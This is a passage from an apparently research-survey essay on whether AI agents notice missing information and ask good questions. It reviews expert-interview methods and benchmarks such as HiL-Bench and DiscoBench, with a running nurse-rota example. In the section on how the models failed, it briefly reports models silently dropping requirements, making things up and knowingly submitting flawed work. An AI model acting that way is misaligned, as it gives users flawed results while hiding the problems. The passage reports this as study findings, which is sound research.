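Researchers call these and many other techniques cognitive task analysis, which means finding out what kinds of thinking a job requires. Militello cites one count of more than 100 methods. Many take long practice to use well, so the US Navy sponsored a simpler set for the people who design its training courses. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes this set, which consists of three interviews.

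In the first, the interviewer asks the expert to divide the job into three to six steps and say which need difficult thinking. In the second, the interviewer asks for a real example of each of eight aspects of expertise, such as improvising, noticing that something is wrong and working around the limits of the equipment. In the third, the expert works through an invented incident, and the interviewer then asks what they noticed, what they would do and where a beginner would go wrong.

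The questions come from research on experts in general, so an interviewer can use them in any field. To test them, the researchers recruited 23 psychology students, of whom 12 interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval technicians who identify threats from electronic signals. Eleven of the students used the new method after a six-hour workshop, and the others held unstructured interviews. The students then wrote training materials for people with experience of the job to rate. The students who used the method got these results:

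| Ratings of the students' work | Firefighting | Electronic warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Information that only experienced staff would be likely to know | 95% | 90% |
| Changes to the training manual that were accurate | 89% | 65% |
| Learning objectives that were accurate | 92% | 54% |

After one day of training, then, outsiders could get experts to talk about things that beginners don't know. In electronic warfare, however, one rater judged only 54% of the learning objectives they wrote to be accurate. That figure is uncertain, because the two raters in this field agreed on only 68% of the objectives. Militello and colleagues blame the unfamiliar vocabulary, and the raters could often tell what an outsider had meant despite the wrong wording. An agent in a field it knew little about could likewise ask a good question, get a good answer and write it down wrong.

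Militello and colleagues also found few differences between students who used the method and students who held unstructured interviews. This weakens the case for a purely general procedure. Agarwal and Tanniru's structure, which clearly helped, included a model of the decision under discussion, whereas this method's questions would suit any field. But the groups were tiny, the students within each group varied a lot, and the two experiments measured different things.

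Specialists in cognitive task analysis usually study a field before they interview anyone in it, so they don't rely on general questions alone. Militello says this study can take several weeks. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, explains that he read up on the basic concepts before interviewing people who interpret aerial photographs of terrain, because it would have made no sense to use experts' time on questions like "What is limestone?" Language models' training already covers much of this background reading.

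Hoffman also describes a weather forecaster who judged when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of a building she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots wouldn't be able to take off until after lunch. Reading official procedures would probably not have revealed this rule, but she could explain it in an interview.

### Do experts leave out 70% of their decisions?

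People who write about training often say that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions when they describe a task. The figure comes largely from research on surgeons.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe a complex procedure. Surgeons who described it from memory, without help, omitted almost 70% of the information a novice would need, including both actions and decisions. Cognitive task analysis captured more of both.

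*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) gives a separate figure for decisions. Researchers filmed three experts at the University of Southern California teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed the same experts, as well as three other surgeons, and drew up a master list of 46 steps: 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

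While teaching, the experts left out an average of 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. The 73% comes from only three experts and five decisions, or about 11 omissions out of a possible 15. Across all 46 steps, the experts left out about 60%.

In the interviews, the experts first described the operation without prompting and mentioned an average of 20 steps (44%). Prompting raised the average to 31 (66%), recovering 11 of the 26 steps that the average expert had left out. The other 15 were still missing, even though the interviewers specialise in finding such omissions.

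Pooling several experts' answers helps fill the remaining gaps. If three experts each mentioned 66% of the steps and their omissions were independent, together they would mention about 96%. In practice, they would probably mention fewer, because people with similar training take similar things for granted. An agent learning one ward's rules may also have only the manager, and perhaps a deputy, to ask.

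This study counted an omission whenever an expert didn't mention a step on the master list. That could include steps an expert didn't take because they used a slightly different technique, or steps a teacher showed without describing. Surgeons also practise an operation until many of the steps become automatic, while rota-making is slower and more deliberate. For these reasons, 70% is a poor estimate of how much a ward manager would leave out. The gain from prompting is more useful, because the researchers compared each expert's prompted and unprompted answers.

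Riggle, McCrory and colleagues (2013) note that cognitive task analysis takes a lot of time from many experts, and suggest that it may be unnecessary for procedures with a fixed, well-documented sequence of steps, such as inserting a central venous catheter. An agent could learn such a sequence by reading.

### Language models as interviewers

A language model could take over much of the interviewer's work. It can read a field's manuals in minutes and apply every question in the critical decision method without needing a workshop. Researchers have begun to use models this way. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Zuin and colleagues and by Kuks and colleagues, in which models question employees to collect information scattered across an organisation. Cho and colleagues say it remains unclear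 how well the knowledge that models put into words helps people make decisions.

AI developers also have a knowledge acquisition problem, since they want experts' reasoning as training data. In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) tested whether an expert gives better material when someone asks questions. Xu, an expert on narrative fiction, produced 20 pieces of reasoning in conversation with Zou, who acted as the knowledge engineer, and wrote another 20 alone. Three language models then rated all 40 without being told which came from the conversations.

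The conversations scored far higher for how natural the reasoning seemed, averaging 4.80 against 1.30. They also scored somewhat higher for completeness, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Xu's solo writing packed in significantly more information. So the questions changed how Xu explained things, but there is no firm evidence that they brought out more of what Xu knew. Zou and Xu were the only participants, and transcripts of two people talking are likely to sound natural.

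### Learning from decisions instead of explanations

An agent could also study an expert's decisions and work out the reasons for itself. Cho and colleagues tested this on maths tutoring. They used 700 online exchanges between novice tutors and primary-school pupils. Each exchange ended with the pupil making a mistake, and came with the tutor's actual reply and one that an expert teacher would have given.

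The researchers who made the collection had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues compared this guide with guides written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It wrote one using only what it already knew. For two others, it first saw 320 of the exchanges, with both replies, and had to work out how the experts were thinking. One of these two had to have three steps, like the interview-based guide, and the other could take any form.

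Cho and colleagues tested the guides by having GPT-4o use each one to respond to pupils' mistakes in 122 new exchanges. They also had 456 people who had never tutored maths respond to five mistakes each, most of them with the help of a guide. GPT-4o scored all the replies out of 10.

| Source of the guide | GPT-4o's gain over having no guide | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | – | 0.84 |
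| Interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, from examples, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, from examples, in any form | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The free-form guide based on examples did significantly better than the guide from the interviews in both tests. Novices using it scored slightly higher than the experts, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

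For an agent that relies on questions, the more important result is that the guide from the interviews did no better than the one GPT-4o wrote without any examples. Nisbett and Wilson judged an explanation by whether it beat an outsider's guess, and here the guess was about as useful as the experts' account. However, so much has been written about maths teaching that GPT-4o could guess at it more easily than at the habits of one particular school.

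The paper's title claims more than this experiment can support. Most of the advantage over the interview guide came from replies that sounded more caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either test. The first step in the best guide was to acknowledge the pupil's effort. The expert tutors' guide also included encouragement, but only as one of ten possible strategies, where a novice could easily miss it. So the experts may have known what mattered and been able to say it, but ended up with a guide that was hard to use.

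The scores also depend on GPT-4o's judgments. When eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54). The main results held when Cho and colleagues repeated the first test with two newer Claude models. With the older, weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the guide from the interviews beat all the guides the model wrote itself.

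The original researchers collected the examples by showing expert teachers a mistake and asking how they would have responded. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on experts to explain their methods, but not against asking them to judge particular cases, such as a draft rota.

Old rotas would provide examples without taking any of the manager's time, but they are easier to interpret for an agent that knows what to look for. Suppose two newly qualified nurses have not shared a night in six months. If the ward put five of its thirty nurses on each night at random, any given pair would have only about a 1.5% chance of this, but six or seven of the ward's 435 pairs would probably go that long without sharing a night. An agent that knew inexperience mattered at night could check the new nurses first, then ask the manager whether keeping them apart was a rule, while an agent that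 knew nothing about nursing would have no reason to single them out.

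## Do language models notice when they need to ask?

These interview methods can only help an agent that notices it is missing information. Researchers test whether language models notice by removing some details from tasks the models can already do and giving them a way to ask for what is missing.

### Three hundred tasks with gaps

In April 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, released a test called HiL-Bench. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators altered 150 programming tasks and 150 database-query tasks, adding about three to five gaps to each, 1,131 in all. Of these gaps, 42% are missing details, such as the time limit in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request about countries in the Middle East, which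 people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

The agent can question a simulated human, which is another language model with a list of the missing details. If a question targets one of those details, the agent receives it; otherwise, it receives only the words "irrelevant question". The agent's instructions mention a knowledgeable collaborator and tell it to ask about anything it can't work out from the files or the database.

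Elfeki and colleagues score the asking in three ways. Recall is the share of a task's gaps that the agent asks a relevant question about. Precision is the share of its questions that are relevant to some gap. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks about everything gets a low Ask-F1 score. Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which uncover a different gap each. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

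On the database tasks, four leading models of the time got these results, where success means a correct solution in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Success with all details given | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 53% |
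| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The models did worse on the programming tasks. Their success rates fell from 64–88% to 2–12%, and no model asked about more than 38% of the gaps.

The success rates understate how many gaps some of these models noticed, because an agent has to fill every gap to solve a task. If an agent has an independent 62% chance of finding each of four gaps, it will find all four in only 15% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 38% of the time, which is exactly what Claude scored. The same calculation gives 34% for Gemini, which also matches its score. The match is partly luck, since the gaps in a task are unlikely to be independent and a model can fail even when it has every answer. For GPT-5.4 Pro the calculation gives less than 1%, so that model presumably found all the gaps in a few tasks and hardly any in the rest. Whether a user would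 be as strict as the benchmark depends on the gap. A ward manager might forgive a rota that broke one local rule in four, but probably not if it was the rule about new nurses at night.

This comparison tests the middle claim. In spring 2026, agents did far worse when they had to ask for the details than when they were given them.

### How the models failed

Elfeki and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by what went wrong. OpenAI's two models asked between one and two questions per task and mostly built their solutions on false assumptions. When a task called for mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" without saying so and looked for badges of any kind. In another task, it had information that a database column did not exist but wrote a query using it anyway.

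Gemini asked the most questions on the database tasks, 6.6 per task, but fewer than half were relevant. Only Claude said outright that a task was impossible as it stood, though it often submitted an answer anyway. *HiL-Bench* (2026), a shorter account on Scale's blog, reports that Claude recognised it was stuck in 45% of its "alignment failures", meaning attempts in which a model pursued the wrong goal, made something up or knowingly submitted bad work. That was nine of 20 attempts, on database tasks where Claude had nobody to ask. With the simulated human available, it was eight of 20. The pattern probably holds, but the evidence is only a few cases.

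The researchers attribute these patterns to the models, but they ran every model in the same software, so they couldn't measure the software's effect. In AM-Bench, which paired several models with several such programs, Huang and colleagues found that the rate at which agents asked for information varied more between programs (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than between models (3.9). A company whose agent asks too little may do better by changing the software around the model than by changing the model.

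The models noticed fewer gaps in programming, which is surprising because they know it extremely well. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that the models had seen so many common patterns in code that they filled a gap with a plausible one instead of asking, whereas a database's peculiar terms made it easier to see that something was missing. They did not test this explanation, and the difference may also arise because a large body of code is harder to search than a database. But their explanation fits what the analysts told Hadar and colleagues about experience making them rigid, and it gives reason to doubt that more domain knowledge always leads to more questions.

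### Taking away the database

One experiment bears directly on whether an agent can notice what is missing from a setting it doesn't know. Claude Opus 4.6's recall on the database tasks fell from 63% to 11% when it had the written request and the simulated human but could not look at the database, run queries or read the notes on how the business defined its terms.

The fall was smallest for contradictions, which an agent can often spot in the request itself, and was concentrated in missing and ambiguous details. For example, a request that mentions a school's "overall" rating seems clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven columns with similar labels, any of which might be the one meant. Similarly, "put someone experienced on every night" might seem clear to a rota agent until it saw that the staff list recorded years since qualifying, years on the ward and pay band.

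The model had the same training in both conditions, so its general knowledge of databases and business didn't change. It asked about roughly one gap in nine with that knowledge alone, and nearly two in three once it could look through the business's files. This is strong evidence against the idea that a clever questioner can start from nothing, and it resembles Miyake and Norman's experiment, where the manual gave students something to be puzzled by. The result is more favorable to the middle claim, because Claude could see most of the gaps after some time with the files, without years in the business.

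The size of the drop partly reflects the study's design. Elfeki and colleagues chose gaps that emerge during the work, and they ran this test on one model and one kind of task. The simulated human also treats broad questions as irrelevant, so an agent that couldn't see the database would have learned nothing from the obvious opening question, "Is there anything I should know about how you define these terms?", which a real colleague would have answered.

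This would help a rota agent only if its files showed some sign of the pairing rule. Last year's rotas do, if the agent checks who worked with whom, but the staff list and shift numbers don't. A manager who wants good questions should therefore include those rotas with the request.

### Newer models ask better

Models have improved a good deal since then. In May 2026, Trinh, Luu and colleagues wrote in *HiL-Dynamics* that agents that had to ask for missing details scored around 30% at best. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77% and GPT-6 Astra scores 65%, each plus or minus about five points. GPT-5.3-Codex scores lowest, at 4%. These figures appear to be success rates over both kinds of task.

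By the same rough calculation as before, a success rate of 80% implies that the best model asks about at least four out of five gaps. So the finding that leading models rarely notice when they lack information is out of date, at least for tasks like these.

It is harder to say how far the gap has closed, because the leaderboard doesn't give the newer models' scores with all the details supplied. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the leaderboard but averaged 25% over the two kinds of task in the original paper, so the test or the scoring must have changed, and only comparisons within the leaderboard are safe. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, so some developers may have trained on them. They may also have trained their models to ask, since Elfeki and colleagues had shown that this works. Recent models don't all score well, and Mistral Large 4, a new entry, scores 35%.

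HiL-Bench also tells every model that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when stuck. Users rarely include this in their prompts. Other experiments omit the reminder, but they used older models.

### Recognising ambiguity but answering anyway

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 short factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous. But when the task was to answer, the models asked for clarification in at most about 5% of cases, and usually far fewer.

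Su and Cardie think this results from training, since people tend to reward direct answers and a model learns not to express uncertainty. That is plausible, though they didn't test it. The contrast is also weaker than it looks. Many of the models called clear questions ambiguous too, some more than half the time, so part of their apparent recognition was a tendency to call questions ambiguous whether or not they were. The answering task also encouraged answers rather than questions. A model that named all three actresses would count as having simply answered, although most people would find that more useful than being asked which film they meant.

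Still, the gap between 60% and 5% is too large for these points to explain. A model can know enough to see an ambiguity but not use that knowledge unless asked to. A simple remedy for a rota agent may be to have it list what the request leaves open, as a separate task, before it starts.

When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often. This seems to conflict with the HiL-Bench experiment, in which access to the database helped Claude notice gaps. The reason may be that the database's seven rating columns showed the alternatives side by side, while a passage about one film of *Annie* supplies an answer and makes the question look settled. A general guide to rostering could likewise make the job look complete to a rota agent that still lacks the ward's own rules.

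Search agents are similarly reluctant to ask. *INTERACTCOMP* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions that each fit both an obscure answer and a famous one. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile and the other side tries to intercept it. The answer is hornussen, a Swiss game in which players strike a puck with a long rod and defenders block it with wooden boards, but the description also fits baseball. The agent could search the web and ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knew about the puck.

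Deng and colleagues tested 17 models, and GPT-5 did best, answering correctly 14% of the time. When it had the user's information from the start, its accuracy was 68%. The instructions said that the models' first understanding was probably incomplete, but most models asked few questions. Raising the limit from five turns to 20 increased GPT-5's average from 1.1 questions to 1.9. When the researchers required it to ask at least eight questions before answering, its accuracy doubled from 20% to 40%.

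The researchers conclude that the models were overconfident rather than incapable. Overconfidence explains part of GPT-5's shortfall, but 40% is still well below 68%, and one smaller model, GPT-4o mini, did worse when forced to ask. Yes-or-no questions are a slow way to discover a sport one has never heard of. The scores were also low partly by design, because the researchers rewrote any question that at least two of three test models, including GPT-5, could answer without the user's help. Knowing about both readings of a request also helps an agent notice that it is ambiguous. An agent that knows only baseball has no reason to think the description could fit another sport.

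### Searching when it would be better to ask

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) places the ambiguities later in the task. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, each requiring a chain of web searches with one to three ambiguous steps. At each ambiguous step, a simulated user gives the agent a clue if it asks for one.

What happened at an ambiguous step depended heavily on what the agent did there:

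| Behaviour at an ambiguous step | Average share of steps passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93% |
| Guessed with little searching | 57% |
| Searched a great deal, then guessed | 52% |

Tao and colleagues read the bottom row as a distinct kind of failure. An agent that keeps searching has probably found several candidates and detected that it can't choose between them, but it doesn't ask the one person who could settle it. That reading seems right, but the figures don't show that searching does harm, because agents presumably search longest at the hardest steps, where any guess is more likely to be wrong. The 93% is also unsurprising, since the researchers wrote each clue to resolve the ambiguity.

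Reminding models to look for ambiguity helped them notice it. Tao and colleagues ran most of the models twice, once with neutral instructions and once with advice to watch for ambiguity and ask about it. The average score for detecting ambiguity, which combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does, rose from 45% to 65%. The share of correct final answers rose only from 29% to 34%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell slightly. Instructions alone worked less well for Li and colleagues, whose models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

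The models in DiscoBench were often better at noticing a factual error in a request than a missing criterion, such as how to rank the candidates. A missing criterion doesn't conflict with anything the agent finds, as an error does. Similarly, in HiL-Bench, contradictions were the type of gap that Claude detected best without the database. AM-Bench also fits this pattern. Huang and colleagues estimated how much its agents would gain if somebody supplied the information they asked for. When the goal was unclear or missing, their completion rate would rise by about 15 percentage points. When constraints were unclear or missing, the share of runs that respected them would rise by only 4.5 points, perhaps because the agents seldom asked about the constraints they were breaking. A rule about which nurses to keep apart is such a constraint, and a draft that breaks it looks as good as one that follows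 it.

### Vague requests from researchers

Designers invented most of the gaps in these tests, but *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* started from real ones. Three junior researchers used an AI research agent for two weeks and, when a report wasn't what they wanted, rewrote the request and tried again. The study compared the first and last versions of 203 requests and found that 176 of the first versions lacked something the last one contained. The most common omission was the scope, such as a period or a population, followed by the technical term for what the researchers meant and then their preferences about the answer.

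The study then removed the same kinds of detail from requests in three existing benchmarks and gave the requests to three agents, without hinting that any might be incomplete. When all the removable details were gone, GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases across the benchmarks. The other two agents, both smaller models trained specially for research, asked in 2% or fewer. Agents more often stated an assumption and went ahead, and most often they showed no sign of noticing that details were missing.

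On one benchmark, reports written from the vaguest requests scored 60% to 65% lower than those written from complete ones. Their citations were about as accurate, so the user would receive a well-sourced report on somewhat the wrong subject. For example, when a question about the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* and the nets it makes to trap worms became a question about "a fungus", one agent's report strayed to the subject of mushrooms.

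Some omissions didn't call for a question. For example, removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about how a drug treats eczema didn't change the score, because the answer covered severe cases anyway. Asking about severity would have wasted the user's time, but the study would still count an agent that didn't ask as unaware.

It is also unclear from the logs whether asking would have worked. These researchers revised their requests after reading a report, and they may have thought of some of the additions only then. If the agent had asked at the start which fungus they meant, a researcher who didn't yet know its name could not have answered.

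### Every gap has an answer

In HiL-Bench, the simulated human always has the answer. Elfeki and colleagues kept only gaps with a single, unambiguous resolution, such as a timeout in milliseconds or an exact colour code. Tao and colleagues required each ambiguity to be resolvable with one clue from the user, and left subjective preferences for future work. Deng and colleagues' simulated user consults a written description of the right answer.

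A program can mark thousands of attempts automatically only if somebody has written down what counts as correct, so these benchmarks test whether a model asks when asking is sure to work. They don't cover tacit knowledge or preferences that form only as the person answers. A model could fill every gap in HiL-Bench and still learn very little from the head nurse who finds a draft unnatural and can't say why, or from the manager who sincerely denies caring who works on Fridays.

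HiL-Bench also excludes gaps that an experienced programmer could fill with a sensible default, such as retrying a failed connection three times. Knowing the field can therefore help an agent notice a gap in the benchmark but hardly ever helps to fill one, whereas on a real ward much of what the manager leaves out is ordinary practice. The benchmark also excludes requirements that no reasonable engineer would think to consider, which rules out cases like the two senior nurses who never share a Sunday because of an old quarrel.

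In some ways, a real manager would help the models more than a simulated one, by finding something to answer in a vague question and perhaps by mentioning the pairing rule while answering a different one. But real people are also less reliable than simulated ones, even about plain facts. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Zhou (2026) had 19 people, each holding facts that the AI agents lacked, work with the agents on the kind of planning task that includes scheduling drivers and assigning nurses. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a simulated user before Zhou adjusted it to behave more like these people.

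## Do models ask about the right things?

An agent that notices it is missing information can still ask about the wrong thing, like the rota agent that asked about colours. To judge whether an agent's questions are the right ones, researchers have to know which facts the task needed.

A model's final answer is a poor guide to whether it asked about the right things. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into conversations with a simulated patient who at first gave only an age, a sex and a main complaint. Models of the time, including GPT-4, were 11.3% less accurate when prompted to ask questions than when they answered from the same limited information without asking. But a model can also do fairly well on this test without learning anything more about the patient. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang and colleagues) gave a mid-sized model only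 the opening information and no chance to ask, and it still picked the right answer roughly 60% to 70% of the time.

### Puzzles with known gaps

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoided this problem by using tasks that lack exactly one fact. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, a model has to ask how many she started with to work out how many are left. Leading models of the time picked the right question from a list more than 80% of the time in school maths but only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning, even for problems they could solve when given all the facts.

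Huang and colleagues extended this approach to tasks that lack several facts. Their test, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in maths, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In a fuller version of their guessing game, the animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking about gills identifies the shark, asking about eggs separates the dolphin from the other two, and asking about feathers separates the penguin from the turtle. No two of these questions would settle every case, so the problem lacks three facts. The researchers pair the same opening information with different hidden answers, so a model can't succeed by always guessing the most likely animal.

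In the logic puzzles, a model gets some facts about a person called Alice and rules such as "if Alice is strange and jittery, she is stubborn", and has to work out whether she has some other trait. Huang and colleagues first asked models how many more facts they would need. The models almost never answered zero (0.6% of puzzles), but when two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of the puzzles missing one fact, 50% of those missing two and 25.5% of those missing three.

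The models did worse when they had to name the missing facts. No model chose exactly the right set for more than 40% of the puzzles that lacked two facts, or 20% of those that lacked three. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little, and with three missing it didn't help GPT-5, which chose the right set 17.5% of the time without being told and 16.5% when told. The logic itself wasn't the obstacle, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B solved at least 99% of the puzzles once it had the facts it needed. When told that three facts were missing, it named the right three only 13% of the time.

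Exact matching is a harsh test, though. When one fact was missing, GPT-5 named only that fact 31% of the time, but it listed the fact in nearly two-thirds of cases, so many of its failures came from asking for too much. The models also had to choose all their questions in advance. When GPT-5 could ask one question at a time and read each answer, it gathered enough information in 95.5% of the puzzles that lacked three facts, although it usually kept asking after it had enough. Gemini 3 Flash, which tended to stop sooner, did so in only 40.5%.

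A bad first question did little harm if the second was good. For 12 of 14 models, the chance of ending up with enough information was then within five percentage points of the chance after a good first question. An agent that sends the manager all its questions at the start can't recover from a bad one in this way.

The models had more trouble with fine distinctions than with broad ones. In games of 20 questions, they quickly found the general category but often couldn't separate the last few candidates. GPT-5 identified only 54% of a set of everyday things. A rota agent might learn that the manager wants experienced staff on at night without learning who counts as experienced. But GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models have improved a great deal on HiL-Bench, so they may also be better at fine distinctions.

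The logic puzzles gave the models every rule they needed, so their mistakes can't be due to a lack of domain knowledge. In medicine, a model has to know the rules already.

### Asking in the right order

Huang and colleagues built their medical problems from decision trees in textbooks and clinical guidelines. In one example, a 35-year-old has arm pain. The model asks where it is worst, and the patient says the hand. It then asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold, which they don't, and whether a finger clicks or catches painfully when it bends, which it does. The answers point to trigger finger. If the pain had been worst in the forearm, the tree would have led to a question about redness instead.

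The models chose from a list of permitted questions, which included irrelevant ones from other conditions. When three facts were missing, GPT-5-mini got these results:

| Questions GPT-5-mini asked | Conversations | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All the needed ones, in the tree's order | 61 | 82% |
| All the needed ones, in another order | 60 | 62% |
| Only some of them, in order | 210 | 53% |
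| Only some of them, out of order | 31 | 26% |

The first two rows differ by 20 points even though the model had the same three facts in both cases. The order of the questions may not have caused the errors, since the researchers observed the order rather than assigning it. A model that doesn't know how doctors reach a diagnosis is likely to ask questions in a strange order and also to misread the answers. Either way, the structure of the field matters, because an earlier answer determines which question is worth asking next and what the reply will mean.

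The list of permitted questions worked like a checklist that included every needed question, but GPT-5-mini asked all the needed ones in only a third of these conversations. Someone else's list is therefore much less useful to an agent that doesn't know which items matter in a given case.

Huang and colleagues then gave four models all 59 decision trees from the source textbook. With three facts missing, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 56% to 88%. It now asked all the needed questions in 70% of conversations, and when it did, it asked them in the right order 94% of the time, up from 50%. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a very small open-weight model, rose from 32% to 78%. GPT-5 scored 67% on the same kind of problem without the trees.

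This comes close to testing the strong claim. The models could ask questions in both conditions, and asking did not make up for not knowing how the diagnosis worked. But the test favoured the models that had the trees, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote the problems from those same trees, in the same words, so a model could find the matching tree and follow its branches. A ward manager's handbook would rarely match a request so closely. The trees also showed the models what to conclude from the answers, so better questions account for only part of the gain.

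### Specialist knowledge in medicine and law

In *Linking Knowledge to Care*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) evaluated only the questions that models asked. Models read a patient's message and wrote follow-up questions, and the researchers measured how many questions these covered from a reference list based on experts' work. Some models could use a medical knowledge graph, a network that links symptoms, diseases and other concepts. For a man with sharp stomach pains and gas, the graph led to a question about unintentional weight loss, which was on the reference list.

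On one set of cases, a Claude Sonnet model writing 20 questions each time covered 64% of the reference questions by itself and 72% with the graph. On another set, where it wrote 40, it covered 72% by itself and 81% with the graph. The method with the graph also had the model list possible diagnoses and ask what would rule each one out, which could have helped without any added knowledge. The gain over an earlier method with similar steps but no graph was six or seven points.

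The improvement is modest, probably because Claude already knew a lot of medicine. Specialist training made a similar difference. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, covered 67% of the reference questions on the first set of cases, while GPT-4o covered 61%. These scores measure how closely a model's questions resemble an expert's, but not whether the answers would have led to a better diagnosis.

In law, specialist models did worse than the best general ones. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 432 Chinese civil judgments to create consultations in which a client leaves out facts that bear on the main point in dispute. A model had up to two chances to ask, and succeeded if at least one question was relevant to the dispute and answerable from the facts of the case. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 74% of consultations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73%. Two models trained on Chinese law, LegalOne-8B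 and LawLLM-7B, succeeded in 62% and 39%.

The legal models were far smaller than these general ones, so this comparison can't separate knowledge of law from overall ability. General models are also trained on plenty of legal text. LegalOne-8B was better than all five open-weight general models in the study at recognising whether a consultation was complete, so its training may have helped it more with recognising missing information than with asking for it.

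A small experiment with people gives clearer evidence that legal knowledge helps someone pick out the facts that matter. Zhang and colleagues had 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, study a real case for two minutes and then describe it from memory to a legal assistant. The law students mentioned 87% of the key details and the others 68%, in messages of similar length, though law students may also remember legal cases better. Unlike the ward manager, who knows the ward better than any agent does, a client without legal training has the facts but can't tell which ones are important, so the questioner has to know.

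Even after the models asked questions about the incomplete consultations, their predictions of the courts' decisions were on average about 24% worse than when they had the complete consultations.

### What bug reports leave out

A question can be relevant and still waste the user's time if the answer would make little difference to the result. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this using reports of software bugs and other problems, which are often incomplete. They sorted the gaps in 112 vague reports into six categories. When they removed some of these categories of information from other reports, a coding agent's success rate at making the repairs fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

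The researchers estimated how much each category mattered using Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a result among the factors that contributed to it.

| Type of information | Vague reports that lacked it | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong, such as an error message | 65% | 34.0% |
| How to carry out the fix | 37% | 18.4% |
| Software version and settings | 3% | 16.3% |
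| Steps that reproduce the problem | 12% | 14.3% |
| What should happen instead | 33% | 10.5% |
| Outside references | 15% | 6.5% |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the information people most often leave out is not necessarily what most affects success. Their table supports this only in part, because error information ranks first both in how often it was missing and in how much it mattered. (The paper's text contradicts the table, stating that reports most often lacked the expected behaviour.) Lower-ranked items fit the conclusion better. Reports rarely lacked the software version, but it seemed to matter more than the expected behaviour, which a third of them lacked. The order of importance is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap.

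The general point is sensible even if the ranking is shaky. Most ward managers probably don't say how they want the rota laid out, and few rotas fail because of their layout. An agent that asked first about whatever requests usually omit could easily use up its questions on details like that. To choose better questions, it has to know what tends to go wrong with rotas.

### Questions that people can answer

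Vijayvargiya and colleagues also compared questions that a user could and couldn't be expected to answer. They counted a question as answerable if the vague version of a report lacked the information but the full version contained it. Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions passed this test. These are some of the paper's examples:

| Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|
| Share the stack trace (a record of what the program was doing when it failed) | What is the middleware execution order? |
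| Which Python version? | What is the optimal version? |
| Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this | Describe your entire architecture |
| Run a test and share the output | What would happen if you refactored? |

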